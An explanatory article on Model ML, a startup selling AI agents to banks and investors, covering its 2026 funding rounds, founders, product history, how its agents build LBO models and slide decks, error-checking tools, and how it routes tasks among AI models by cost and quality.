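# Model ML's $250 million funding round and its AI agents for banks

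## The deal and the company behind it

Model ML is a software company with headquarters in London and New York. It sells AI agents to banks, consulting firms and investment managers. These agents are programs that carry out multi-step office work with little supervision. English brothers Chaz and Arnie Englander founded the company, and Chaz is chief executive. On 17 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

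Model ML raised the money by selling new shares in a Series B, the round that follows a startup's seed and Series A rounds and usually pays for expansion once a product has customers. General Atlantic, a large American investor in growing companies, and QED Investors, a venture firm that specialises in financial technology, jointly led the round. General Atlantic's press release, *Model ML raises $250 million at $1.5 billion valuation* (2026), lists eight other participants: Y Combinator, 13Books Capital, FT Partners, Latitude, Airtree, Inception Fund, Forestay Capital and Evolution Equity Partners. If the $1.5 billion includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors bought about a sixth of the company.

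Five of these ten investors (QED, Y Combinator, FT Partners, Latitude and 13Books) had also joined the Series A a year earlier, according to the press release for that round, Model ML (2025). Their return is a good sign, since existing shareholders tend to know a company better than outsiders do. But they also gain on paper from a high price for the shares they already hold, so General Atlantic's willingness to pay that price is probably a better sign.

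Model ML puts its total funding at $350 million, about $13 million more than the combined $337 million from the three rounds whose size it has published. Some of the difference presumably came from HSBC Asset Management, which took a stake in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) noted at the time, in *HSBC Asset Management invests in Model ML’s ‘agentic operating system’ for banks*, that neither side had disclosed the amount.

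Model ML plans to spend the new money on expanding its research and engineering teams in London and New York and on deploying its software at more clients. A year earlier, it planned to spend its Series A money first on customer onboarding staff in San Francisco, New York, London and Hong Kong. In 2026, before announcing the Series B, it opened offices in Paris, Madrid, Tokyo, Singapore and, at the end of October, Dubai.

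### The work, and the terms for the software

Junior investment bankers spend much of their time making documents. A pitch deck is a set of slides that a bank uses to propose a deal, or its own services, to a client. A financial model is a spreadsheet that projects a company's finances or value; one common kind calculates what a buyer could afford to pay for a company if the buyer borrowed most of the price. An investment memo sets out the case for an investment for the committee that decides whether to make it. A due diligence report describes what a team found when it checked a company's records and claims before a deal.

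The same figures appear in all of these. When a company publishes new results, somebody has to update the spreadsheet, then the charts that draw on it and every slide and footnote that quotes it, and check that everything agrees. Bloomberg's *Junior Bankers Sick of Grunt Work Build an AI Tool* (2026) opens with three young bankers in a Manhattan apartment in late 2021, working late into the night on spreadsheets and moving logos around on slides. Their roommate, Gabriel Stengel, had just left the bank Lazard to write software that would do this work for them. The project became Rogo, which EconoTimes' *Model ML Raises $250 Million in Round Valuing It at $1.5 Billion* (2026) names among the startups working on the same problem as Model ML.

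Chaz Englander gives a similar account in *He sold his first 2 startups*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast Product Market Fit Show. Junior staff often work fourteen to sixteen hours a day, he said, and very little of it is analysis: "You're just putting it together, repackaging it, and sending it out." Both accounts come from people who sell a fix for the problem. A much lower figure accompanied Model ML's launch. Chowdhry (2025) reported in *Model ML* that finance professionals in general, not just junior staff, lose five weeks a year to repetitive tasks.

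Any such product runs on an AI model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces more text in response to what it is given. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to AI models bill by the token, so having a model read a 200-page report costs far more than having it read an email.

Frontier models are the most capable models available. Large labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually sell access to them but keep private their trained parameters, the numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines. Model ML calls these models "open-source" and does a growing share of its work on versions it has trained further.

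An AI model on its own can only produce output. It can't open a spreadsheet or search a bank's files. The software around the model, called the harness, makes that possible by giving it tools, documents, memory and instructions, and by deciding what happens at each step. An AI agent is a model and a harness running together in a loop. For example, if a banker wants a table updated with a company's latest results, the model produces a plan and a request for the accounts, the harness fetches them and feeds the text back, and the model produces the next request. This repeats until the table is finished.

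Model ML's own contribution is mostly the harness, and the company now describes itself as a "vertical" harness, meaning one that serves a single industry. Ajinkya Patwardhan, who sells the product in the Middle East, told Yovchev (2026) in *Model ML Dubai Plans as Sovereign Funds & Banks Adopt AI* that a little over a year earlier, clients struggled to see how a vertical harness differed from what a frontier lab sells, but that they now issue formal requests for bids for one.

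### Two earlier companies and a family office

The Englanders had already sold two companies, neither of them in finance. Fat Llama, started in 2016, was an online marketplace where people rented out cameras, guitars or gardening equipment to others nearby. Chaz Englander raised its first £100,000 by messaging people in London's financial district on LinkedIn and pitching for a thousand pounds or two at a time. The company then joined Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and coaches very young startups.

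Englander says Fat Llama needed about three years to find a product that enough people wanted, and longer to make money on each rental. The brothers then spent six to nine months, and more than half a million in legal fees, on a plan to take the company public by merging it with a listed shell company. The plan fell through shortly before Christmas. The Swedish rental company Hygglo bought Fat Llama instead, for $41.5 million in 2022, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Model ML raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation for bankers’ AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

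Fancy, the second company, was a grocery delivery service that the brothers launched in Newcastle. Its basic app only texted orders to the team, and someone then walked to a corner shop, bought the goods and delivered them. The founding team made the first 1,400 deliveries, which Englander now regards as the best customer research the company ever did. Fancy spread to about fifteen cities in roughly six months. It was trying to raise $100 million and running out of cash when the American delivery company Gopuff bought it.

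Arnie Englander stayed at Gopuff as an engineer for three years. Chaz left, and the brothers set up a small family office, a firm that manages one family's money. They invested in almost anything that interested them, from startups to funds to listed shares. Chaz told the podcast that they broke even overall.

They did get some software out of it. Investment offers arrived by email with sales material, which leaves out whatever might put a buyer off, so the brothers wrote a program that picked up each email and looked for the missing information. It checked whether they knew anybody who knew the founder. It also looked for press coverage and, if the company sold to the public, bad reviews. For a new fund manager, it might look for strong political views on Twitter. Early versions returned a few bullet points, and later ones wrote up the findings as a Word document or a set of slides. Englander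 says the program made the brothers more productive, though not necessarily better investors.

Senior bankers and private equity investors who saw the tool asked to use it, and it became much more useful once capable language models arrived. Sources disagree on when the company started. Lazzaro (2025), in *Model ML, a financial research startup automating Wall Street's grunt work*, dated the start to 2023, as does the company's website (Model ML, 2025), which also places it in Y Combinator's winter 2024 intake. But Gani, in *AI startup raises US$75 mil to take junior bankers' grunt work*, wrote in November 2025 that it had started about a year before. Both dates are probably partly right, since Englander remembers customers pushing the brothers to work on it full time around 2024.

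The first customer was a small investment bank, which also bought shares. It signed up as a design partner, an early client that helps shape a product by using it, and the Englanders worked from its office. Chaz Englander tells other founders that a startup will almost certainly fail if it talks to its design partner once a week, and almost certainly succeed if its founders sit next to the users.

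### What Model ML sold at each round

The company has announced five investments in under two years, and it has described its product differently nearly every time.

| Date | Amount | Lead or sole investor | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $12 million (seed) | Y Combinator and LocalGlobe | A workspace with its own versions of Office programs |
| November 2025 | $75 million (Series A) | FT Partners | A builder of automated workflows |
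| August 2026 | Undisclosed | HSBC Asset Management | An "agentic operating system" |
| November 2026 | $250 million (Series B) | General Atlantic and QED Investors | A personal AI agent for each employee |
| December 2026 | Undisclosed | M12, Microsoft's venture fund | The same agents, inside Microsoft 365 |

Model ML launched publicly on 6 February 2025, the day it announced its seed round. Its later press releases understate the time since then, which makes the company look slightly faster than it was. The Series A release, in November 2025, placed the seed round six months earlier, when it was nine. SiliconANGLE's *Financial AI startup Model ML nabs $75M investment* (2025) also dates the round to February. The Series B release gives the time since launch as 18 months, when it was just over 21. Speed is a large part of how the company's backers talk about it. Nigel Morris, QED's co-founder,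 said of his forty years in financial services, "I have not seen a team build faster" (quoted in Bacudo, 2026, *Model ML raises USD $250 million in Series B round*).

The product Lazzaro saw demonstrated in February 2025 looked a lot like Google Drive. It contained lookalikes of Excel, PowerPoint and Word, so bankers didn't have to take their work out of the workspace, although they could export it to the real file formats. The software also had access to the user's email, files and client records. A user could type in a request for "comps", a table that compares a company with similar ones to judge what it is worth. The software then filled in the columns, linking each figure to its source, and the user could save the set-up and reuse it.

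At that point, Model ML wanted bankers to stop using Microsoft's programs altogether. Chowdhry describes an interface that "replaces Microsoft Office Suite and Google Drive" and that users would mainly talk to. Englander said Model ML had rebuilt the applications from scratch. Switching would be hard for a bank, whose staff have used Excel for their whole careers and whose clients expect Excel files.

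By the Series A, Model ML had stopped pitching a replacement for Office and called itself a "workflow builder". A team would define a repetitive job once, and the software would then produce the finished Word, PowerPoint or Excel file from the firm's data, in its usual format. Englander's example, in Gani's report, was a private equity partner who gets the first draft of an investment memo straight from an email, a draft that would otherwise take a day. The software also checked finished documents for errors before they left the firm. The company had 45 employees by then, though in an earlier conversation with Y Combinator, which Model ML advertises on its site, the brothers had discussed building a billion-dollar company with just ten people.

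FT Partners, an investment bank that works only in financial technology, led the Series A and lists itself as Model ML's financial adviser on that round. Holding both roles is unusual because an adviser normally tries to get good terms for the company raising money, while an investor wants good terms for itself. FT Partners also advised on the HSBC investment and uses Model ML's software.

HSBC has similarly overlapping ties to Model ML. It is a customer, its asset management arm is a shareholder, and its former group chief executive, Sir Noel Quinn, sits on Model ML's advisory board. The other board members named at the Series A include Axel Weber, a former chairman of UBS, and former senior figures from Morgan Stanley, Nomura and Julius Baer. Englander was open about their purpose on the podcast, saying that a bank's buyer has already seen fifty AI tools and that well-known advisers gave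 Model ML's the credibility to stand out. None of this is improper, and a bank that likes a product may well want to invest in the company behind it. But when a Model ML client praises the company in public, it's worth checking whether the client is also a shareholder.

The HSBC money came through a venture programme that mostly invests in other venture funds and occasionally buys into a company directly. By August 2026, the product had become an "agentic operating system". FT Partners described a harness that firms could use to build their own agents, drawing on their internal documents, outside data providers and Model ML's own datasets, and working with Microsoft Office. Model ML said in its announcement that attention in business AI was moving from individual models to the systems needed to put them to use. That view is convenient for a company that makes such systems, but Patwardhan's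 account of clients asking for bids is consistent with it.

Three months later, Model ML's Series B announcement introduced a personal agent for each banker, consultant or investor. The agent is supposed to build up a picture of that person's clients, live deals and preferences, and the announcement says it "does not wait for instructions". If news breaks about a company that a banker covers, the agent is meant to work out whether the news matters and prepare the analysis in the firm's own format.

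Less of this is new than the changes of name suggest. The family office tool already gathered material from many places and turned it into a document, and Englander said on the podcast that "that's kind of what the product does today." The bigger change is in who starts the work. In the 2025 workspace, somebody had to type a request, and a team had to set up a workflow before it could run. The personal agent is supposed to start by itself when something happens, which makes it closer to the brothers' original program, which ran whenever an email came in. But a bank's agent works on clients' deals, while the original program served two people who were investing their own money and could tolerate a bad summary.

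The claims for the product have also grown. In the podcast interview, Englander still called it a productivity tool "to some extent". Dina reports that by November 2026 the agents were "no longer productivity and efficiency tools" but a way for banks to earn money.

Microsoft is the most recent investor, through its venture fund, M12, which bought a stake after the Series B had closed. The $350 million total therefore does not include it. Tech.eu's *Microsoft's M12 backs AI unicorn Model ML in strategic investment* (2026) reported the deal on 2 December. Neither party has disclosed the sum, according to Business Quarter's *Microsoft backs financial services AI platform* (2026). Model ML now runs mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and its agents deliver their work in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, the programs that its first product was built to replace. The two companies say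 they will look for ways to make agents work faster and better in those programs.

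## How the agent turns a request into a finished deck or spreadsheet

Suppose an analyst at a private equity firm asks Model ML's agent whether the firm should buy a certain company, and wants the answer as a spreadsheet and a few slides. The firm would borrow most of the price, and the company's cash flow would repay the loans. This is called a leveraged buyout, or LBO. An LBO model is a financial model that assesses the potential return on such an acquisition, according to *Evolution not revolution*, an article from the large private equity firm EQT.

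The invented company earns $100 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), which bankers use as a rough guide to the cash a business produces. The firm pays $1,000 million for the company, borrowing $600 million and putting in $400 million of its own money as equity. Over the next five years, the company repays $200 million of the debt. The firm then sells the company for $1,300 million, pays off the remaining $400 million of debt and keeps $900 million.

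The $900 million is 2.25 times the firm's $400 million stake. Over five years, that is an annual return of 17.6% (2.25^(1/5) − 1 = 0.176), which bankers call the internal rate of return, or IRR. Of the $500 million gain, $300 million comes from the higher sale price and $200 million from repaying debt, so the result depends heavily on how much debt is left at the end. If $450 million were left, the firm would keep $850 million and earn 16.3% a year.

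### From a request to a plan

The analyst can email the request, speak or type it in Model ML's app, or make it from inside Excel, PowerPoint, Word, Outlook or Teams. Model ML (2026) says the same agent handles all of these, with the same project files and memory, so the analyst could start in an email and continue in Excel without explaining the job again. In Teams, Microsoft's chat program, the agent joins a channel and staff tag it when they want something. Model ML says the agent can also pick a task out of the conversation and run it.

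The fullest account of what happens next is *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a customer story by OpenAI, which sells Model ML some of its AI models. A core agent plans the work, chooses tools, compares the evidence it finds and runs the calculations. The harness sends each step to whichever AI model suits it. For the LBO, a sensible plan would be to find the latest EBITDA and debt, build the forecast, calculate the return and then make the slides.

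The harness groups the agent's tools into toolkits, which the agent loads only when a step calls for them. Some toolkits connect to data, some edit documents, and some provide a place to run code. OpenAI says this keeps the agent focused. An AI model has to read a description of each tool it might use, so a long list uses more tokens and makes a bad choice more likely. Engineers from the two companies worked out the arrangement in person. They traced how the agent planned presentations and picked tools, then rewrote its instructions and changed when each toolkit loads. The harness also keeps the original request visible to the AI model throughout. In a long job, the request could otherwise get lost among hundreds of pages of source material.

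Englander said in OpenAI's *Model ML is helping financial firms rebuild with AI* (2025) that Model ML had moved part of its harness, the basic agent loop including tool calls, onto OpenAI's Agents SDK, a ready-made kit for building agents. When somebody else ships a better component, he said, "we just plug it in and delete our code." The set-up may have changed since then, but it suggests that the loop was relatively easy to copy. The data connections, the document tools and each client's settings probably take more work.

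### Finding the numbers

For the LBO, the agent needs the company's accounts, its debts and the prices of similar deals. Model ML connects to S&P Capital IQ and FactSet, which sell company accounts, ownership records and analysts' forecasts, and to PitchBook, which covers more than 9.8 million private companies and 3 million deals. Third Bridge supplies interviews with industry experts. The agent can also draw on the client firm's own email, shared drives, client records, call transcripts, past presentations and large databases.

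Model ML's clients still have to pay the data suppliers. PitchBook, for example, says users need a PitchBook licence, or at least a trial, before they can connect it to Model ML. A firm can also add its own systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI agents to data and tools. Model ML says the firm's existing permissions then apply to data from those systems.

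Many of these sources are much too big for an AI model to read. Englander told OpenAI in 2025 that financial datasets can run to hundreds of tables and 20 terabytes, and that a year earlier it had been nearly impossible to build an agent on top of them. The agent works from the schema, a description of the tables and their columns, and writes code that retrieves only the rows it needs. It still has to choose the right column. EBITDA for the last financial year and EBITDA for the last twelve months may be in adjacent columns, and either would look plausible in the spreadsheet.

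Company filings pose a different problem because a number the agent needs may be in a footnote on page 140. Weeks after its Series A, Model ML bought Captide for an undisclosed price. Captide, a startup founded in 2024 by Maurits Brinkman and Miquel Trafí Ruiz, puts filings with the US securities regulator, earnings calls and similar material into a consistent form that AI models can search and cite. When it announced the purchase, Model ML reported more than 2.5 million documents and a billion embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so a search for "debt" can also find a paragraph about "borrowings".

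Captide should therefore help the agent find the note that lists a public company's loans and link the figure in the spreadsheet to that note. Private companies publish much less, so for them the agent would depend more on the data room, the confidential documents that a seller shares with bidders.

### Building files that people can edit

AI models can make arithmetic mistakes, so the agent writes code to do the calculations. For a spreadsheet, it starts from the client's template or a blank workbook, gathers the data, and builds formulas across several tabs. In a good LBO model, the cell that shows the 17.6% return contains a formula rather than a typed number. An associate who thinks the $1,300 million sale price is too optimistic can then change it and see the new return.

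The charts and tables in the slides also need to be native PowerPoint objects that a banker can edit. OpenAI notes that a deck can look polished and still fail in review because its charts are flat pictures or because nobody can tell where the numbers came from. To make the numbers traceable, Model ML gives each one a small footnote that the reviewer can click to open the source passage or database record.

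It's not entirely clear how many figures get a footnote. Model ML's *Verification-Proof Center* (2026) promises one on every factual claim, but the product documentation it quotes says only that outputs "can include" them. Calculated figures such as the 17.6% don't appear in any source document, so they need a link to the spreadsheet instead, where a reviewer has to check the formula.

In June 2025, Model ML described a process with two fixed steps. The user created a "Grid", a structured table that AI agents filled in from many sources, and then exported it into the firm's slide format. The current agent also reviews every slide visually before it returns the file, which presumably means that an AI model examines an image of the slide. This check can catch a heading that runs off the page or a legend that covers a chart, but it would not necessarily catch a wrong number in a neat table.

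In tests that Model ML ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, producing a workbook took about seven minutes and 2.4 million tokens. A finance professional is then supposed to check the assumptions, sources and message before anyone else sees the work.

### What a firm sets up beforehand

Without further instructions, the agent wouldn't know that this firm usually borrows 60% of the price and plans to sell after five years. Model ML lets each client configure five things. Skills record a team's methods, such as its conventions for an LBO or the way it picks comparable companies. Templates are reusable tasks, like "build an LBO" or "draft a memo". A custom agent makes one particular deliverable using the team's own process and format. Memory is what the agent retains about a user, their clients and their last call. Context is the documents, data rooms, client records and email accounts that the agent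 can search.

This is a fairly standard design. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, says agents need clear instructions, tools, memory and boundaries. Model ML's skills and templates are mostly instructions, and the permissions and controls around the agent set its boundaries.

The settings save people from repeating instructions, but they can also carry mistakes from one task to the next. If a skill contains an outdated rule for estimating interest costs, every LBO model that uses it will be wrong in the same way, and comparing deals won't reveal the problem. Memory could also cause errors if the agent used a debt figure from last month's call when the data room had a newer one.

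Model ML's technical staff, whom it calls forward deployed engineers, can help clients build custom agents by working directly with their teams. According to Model ML's *Custom Agents and Forward Deployed Engineers* (2026), the engineers look for the work that the team repeats most often, write a step-by-step specification for it, build the agent and test it on the team's real materials. The agent then runs every day, and the engineers keep refining it. Former bankers, investors and consultants handle the training and help persuade staff to use the agent.

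A custom agent that follows a step-by-step specification has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. The CFA Institute follows Anthropic in distinguishing workflows, where people set the steps in advance, from agents, where the AI model chooses its own. Fixed steps are probably better for a monthly report that should look the same every time, because the team can test them and will notice when one fails. An unusual deal may not fit those steps, and someone has to notice when it doesn't.

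### When a market event starts the work

A feature called Signals runs this kind of chain without a new request. Users define events to watch for across thousands of companies, such as a new filing, a valuation that crosses a set level, or conditions in which an investor could take a listed company private. When one occurs, the agent builds an LBO model, checks the IRR, makes an "Early Look" deck and sends the result to the deal team.

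Suppose the private equity firm has set Signals to look for companies it could buy for no more than ten times EBITDA. A fall in the share price lowers the invented company's price to $1,000 million, exactly ten times EBITDA. The agent fills in the remaining inputs from the firm's conventions and calculates an IRR of 17.6%. The IRR check presumably compares this with the firm's minimum. If the minimum is 15%, the company passes and the deck goes to the team's inbox.

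Someone asked for this work in a general way when they defined the trigger. Model ML traces its event-driven work to AI Modules, the automated workflows it launched in July 2025, which could already run on a schedule or after an event such as an earnings release. The personal agent in the Series B announcement is supposed to go further and judge for itself whether a piece of news matters. It could catch things nobody thought to write a rule for, but its mistakes would be harder to correct. After a false alarm from Signals, the user can look up the rule and change it, while a poor judgement by the agent may have no single cause that a user can find.

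In both cases, people see only the companies that the agent flags. If a data feed overstates the invented company's debt, so that the price comes out at 10.4 times EBITDA, Signals doesn't flag the company and there is no deck to review.

### One stale debt figure

A leveraged buyout (LBO) model will change many times before a deal closes. Suppose an earlier version assumed that $450 million of debt would remain when the company was sold. The lenders then agree to a faster repayment schedule, and the analyst changes the figure in the spreadsheet to $400 million late at night. A slide made that afternoon still shows $450 million.

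| | Spreadsheet now | Slide with one old figure | Slide with all old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $1,300 million | $1,300 million | $1,300 million |
| Debt at sale | $400 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Equity at sale | $900 million | $900 million | $850 million |
| Multiple of stake | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Annual return | 17.6% | 17.6% | 16.3% |

If somebody updated the return but missed the debt, the slide's figures are inconsistent, because $450 million of debt and $900 million of equity add up to $1,350 million, not $1,300 million. A careful reader could find this error without opening the spreadsheet. If nobody updated anything, the figures add up but are out of date, and a reader could discover that only by comparing the slide with the spreadsheet or with another slide that has the new numbers.

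AutoCheck is Model ML's tool for finding such contradictions. Model ML gained it by acquiring Flippr, a company co-founded by former investment banking director Adam Kallaus. Flippr's agents gave feedback on pitch decks and summarised changes between versions of a document. In Tech.eu's *AI powerhouse Model ML acquires Flippr* (2025), Englander said the product had taken almost three years to build.

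The user uploads a deck, chooses which checks to run and can add the firm's style guide. AutoCheck looks for errors in arithmetic, facts, logic, formatting and spelling. It also checks whether each figure agrees everywhere it appears, which bankers call number-tying. Model ML's *AutoCheck* describes the output as a list of errors, warnings and suggestions, each at its exact place in the deck, with a heat map of where they cluster. The team can export an annotated PowerPoint file and a summary for whoever signs off the work.

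An arithmetic check should catch the slide with one old figure, but AutoCheck needs the current spreadsheet to catch the other slide. In *AutoCheck Revolutionises Financial Presentation Reviews with AI*, the company's 2025 launch post for the tool, Englander promised that users would soon be able to check slides against their own datasets, emails and folders as well as FactSet and Capital IQ. Model ML now gives a nearly identical example, in which somebody updated a financial model overnight but not the deck. AutoCheck flags the figures that no longer agree and links each to its source.

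Model ML's *Product Update* (2026) announced that the June 2026 release added AutoFix, which corrects errors directly in PowerPoint. A misspelt word is easy to correct, but when two files give different debt figures, the software has to determine which is right. The newer file isn't always correct, because the latest change to the spreadsheet could itself be the mistake.

Model ML's Excel plug-in is meant to prevent stale slides by pushing a changed assumption through every relevant file in a project, although it can't update a copy that someone saved to a laptop or sent to a client. Model ML also makes interactive web pages that can stay connected to the financial model or freeze at a chosen moment. An investment committee would probably want the frozen version as a record of the numbers it approved.

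Keeping files consistent with one another is a known weakness of agents in this kind of work. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* lists it as one of the main obstacles in an independent test where agents had to produce spreadsheets, decks, reports and emails for the same assignment. AutoCheck is meant to address this weakness, but it is also an AI agent and can miss things. Model ML suggests that a new client run it on ten live decks in the first week and count the errors it catches and misses. That seems a good idea, particularly as the company tells teams to review "only the exceptions", the items AutoCheck has flagged.

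### Errors that every file agrees on

The errors that are harder to catch occur before there are any slides to compare. Suppose the invented company has a second loan of $100 million that will still be outstanding when the firm sells, and the agent misses it because it is described in a separate document in the data room. With that loan included, the firm would keep $800 million, twice its stake. That is a return of 14.9% a year, just below the 15% minimum.

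Nothing in the finished work looks wrong. The spreadsheet and every slide show $400 million of debt, so AutoCheck has no contradiction to flag, and the footnotes lead to a real document that describes a real loan. Someone who has read widely in the data room, or who thinks to ask whether there are other loans, has the best chance of catching the mistake. AutoCheck might also find it if it compared the deck with a data source that includes the missing loan.

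Footnotes are better at exposing misquotation than omission. Model ML tells private equity staff to click on a claim, read the passage and confirm that it says what the AI says it does. It also recommends that firms measure how often this is true when they trial the software. This is sensible advice, and in giving it Model ML concedes that a link to a source doesn't prove the claim. But every citation can pass this check even if the agent has overlooked the most important document in the data room.

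The formulas can also contain mistakes. If the agent counts four years where it should count five, the return comes out at 22.5%, and every slide that takes its figure from the spreadsheet will repeat the error. AutoCheck could catch this on a slide that also shows the stake, the proceeds and the two dates, because the return would not match them. On a summary slide that shows only "22.5%", it would have nothing to recalculate. The agent may also misread the request, for example by modelling the purchase of a whole company when the analyst meant one division. Englander says that users of earlier AI models had to break a task down and specify the output, and that newer models need less of this. But as the agent fills in more for itself, a reviewer has to look for more choices that nobody asked it to make.

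Model ML expects its software to shorten the review too. In one of its illustrations, a partner reviews a section in five minutes instead of thirty by clicking through to the sources of suspect sentences (Model ML, 2026). This kind of review wouldn't catch the missing loan, because the omission wouldn't make any sentence look suspect.

If buyers still pay ten times EBITDA in five years, the company will need EBITDA of $130 million to sell for $1,300 million, which means growing 5.4% a year. The agent can cite analysts' forecasts and past deals to support these assumptions, and AutoCheck can confirm that every page uses the same number. The deal team still has to judge whether the company will grow that fast.

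## How an AI model is chosen for each task, and what that saves

In July 2025, Model ML ran its agents on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to OpenAI. Sixteen months later, General Atlantic described the company as "not tied to any single AI provider". Model ML now tests AI models from many suppliers on financial work, then sends each task to the one that does best on quality, speed and cost, a practice called routing. It also chooses from open-weight models that it has trained further itself.

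OpenAI is still a major supplier. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the harness often picked GPT-5.6 Sol for a step, and that Model ML had moved some workflows to Sol from rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Model ML argues that when four labs sold every model worth considering, price and quality rose together, so a ranking by quality was enough to choose one. It estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the frontier by about six months and cost a fraction as much. Patwardhan, Model ML's salesman in the Middle East, told Yovchev that clients had started asking for products like his partly because AI had become cheaper and open-weight models had improved.

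### What a task costs

Suppliers charge different prices for three kinds of token. New input is text that the AI model hasn't processed before. Cached input is text that the supplier kept from a recent call, which costs less to read again. Output is what the model produces, and it costs the most. The rate card that OpenAI gives its business customers multiplies each count by its price and adds up the results. An agent calls the model many times, so the cost of a task is the sum over all the calls:

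cost = Σ (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)

The number of calls matters a lot because an AI model retains nothing between calls. At each step, the harness has to resend the request, the documents and the results so far.

Suppose a task needs 50,000 input tokens per step, and ignore the output. A model that costs $2 per million tokens and takes 11 steps reads 550,000 tokens, for $1.10. A model that costs $5 per million but takes only 3 steps reads 150,000 tokens, for $0.75. The model with the higher price is the cheaper one to use. (The prices are invented, but Model ML uses the same step counts to make this point.)

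Now suppose the harness sends the same 50,000 tokens at every step, and the supplier charges a tenth of the normal price to read them again. The $2 model costs $0.20 in total, with ten cents for the first step and one cent for each of the other ten. The $5 model costs $0.30, so the $2 model becomes the cheaper of the two.

Caching also makes it expensive to switch models halfway through a task. One model can't use another's cache, so the new model has to read everything at full price. Unless the harness passed on only a summary, giving the $5 model a single step of the $2 model's run would add $0.25, more than the rest of the run combined. OpenAI says Model ML's harness chooses a model for each step, so presumably it has to weigh this cost against the benefit of a better answer.

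Actual prices also depend on caching and prompt length. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price, but there is a 25% surcharge for writing text to the cache. The input price also doubles for any prompt longer than 272,000 tokens. A harness that trims a long document to stay under that limit could therefore save as much as switching to a model at half the price.

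Models with the same listed prices can cost very different amounts to use. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet OpenAI says Astra scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of Fable's cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, and the Fable score leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. Still, prices can't explain the gap, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, half of Astra's price. Most of the difference has to come from the number of tokens used.

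Token counts are not a good measure of cost either. In a hypothetical split where 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.4 million tokens per workbook were cached input, 15% new input and 5% output, the workbook would cost about $4.70 at OpenAI's listed prices, and output would account for more than half.

In its customer story, OpenAI leads with token counts, reporting that Sol used 21% fewer per slide deck than Fable 5. Model ML had earlier put the reduction at 39%, after testing Sol on 20 difficult client workflows before the model's release. The tasks or the harness may have changed between the two runs, but the difference is large for what looks like the same measurement. Model ML now argues that firms should compare dollars per task instead.

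### How Model ML compares the models

Those dollar figures come from the Model ML Composite, a benchmark the company published in August 2026. Model ML tested 13 AI models on hundreds of tasks written by people with finance experience. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and from labs that release open-weight models, such as Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Every model ran inside Model ML's harness with the same tools, document handling and rules for retrying a failed step, so any difference in cost should come from the model. Model ML recorded each call and calculated its cost from the supplier's published prices, including the lower price for cached input.

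When a task has a definite answer, software checks the model's answer against a rule. For example, the return in an LBO model has to be within 0.5% of the expected value. The 16.3% return on the earlier slide with old debt figures would fail, because the right answer was 17.6%. Other rules check whether the debt falls as it should over the years, and whether the money raised for a purchase equals the money spent. For qualities that no rule can capture, such as a slide's style, Model ML uses LLM judges, which are AI models that grade the work against a written rubric. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and a model's result is the average, as a percentage.

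Using one harness for everything makes sense for a company choosing models for its own product, but it's less fair as a general comparison of AI models. OpenAI's engineers helped tune the harness, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than the others. A bank with a different harness could get a different ranking.

Model ML then looks for the cost-quality frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is both better and cheaper. Suppose one model scores 80 and costs $1 per task, another scores 78 and costs $0.20, and a third scores 75 and costs $0.50. The third isn't worth using, because the second scores higher and costs less. The first two are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on whether two extra points are worth $0.80 per task.

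### Where a cheap model is enough

No AI model led in every category in August 2026, and on some tasks the best and worst frontier models were more than 30 points apart. In the table, Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from most to least expensive. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are Anthropic's, Gemini 3.6 Flash is Google's, and GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai.

| Work | Best score | Cheaper option |
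|---|---|---|
| Multi-step financial analysis | Opus 5, then Sol and Fable 5 | None good enough |
| Finding figures in one filing | Fable 5 | Terra, with 93% of the score at about 2% of the cost |
| Searching many documents | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GLM 5.2, a few points lower at a small fraction of the cost |
| Multi-step workflows | Sol | Terra, within a point at a small fraction of the cost |
| Slide decks | Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5, almost tied | Sol, at about a third of Fable 5's cost |
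| Spreadsheets | Sol | Terra, level with Opus 5 at about a quarter of its cost |

The expensive models were worth their price for analysis that compares several companies, such as screening a group of competitors for profit margins or debt. Model ML says these models applied definitions more carefully. They used the figures each company reported, rather than a data supplier's standardised version, and measured every company on the same basis. Mistakes in those choices are easy to make and can still produce a result that looks reasonable.

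Model ML sees the weakest case for paying more when the task is finding a figure in a single filing. Terra scored about 78% on that task, which is 93% of Fable 5's score of 83.7%. But if the scores are shares of questions answered correctly, Terra got roughly six more wrong in every hundred, over a third more than Fable 5.

Whether that matters depends on the cost of a mistake. If Fable 5 cost $1 per question (an invented price), Terra would save $98 on a hundred questions. Switching to Terra would save money overall as long as each extra error cost less than about $17 to find and fix, which is ten minutes of an analyst's time at $100 an hour. That might be worthwhile for a first pass through thousands of documents, but an error that nobody finds before a purchase could cost far more.

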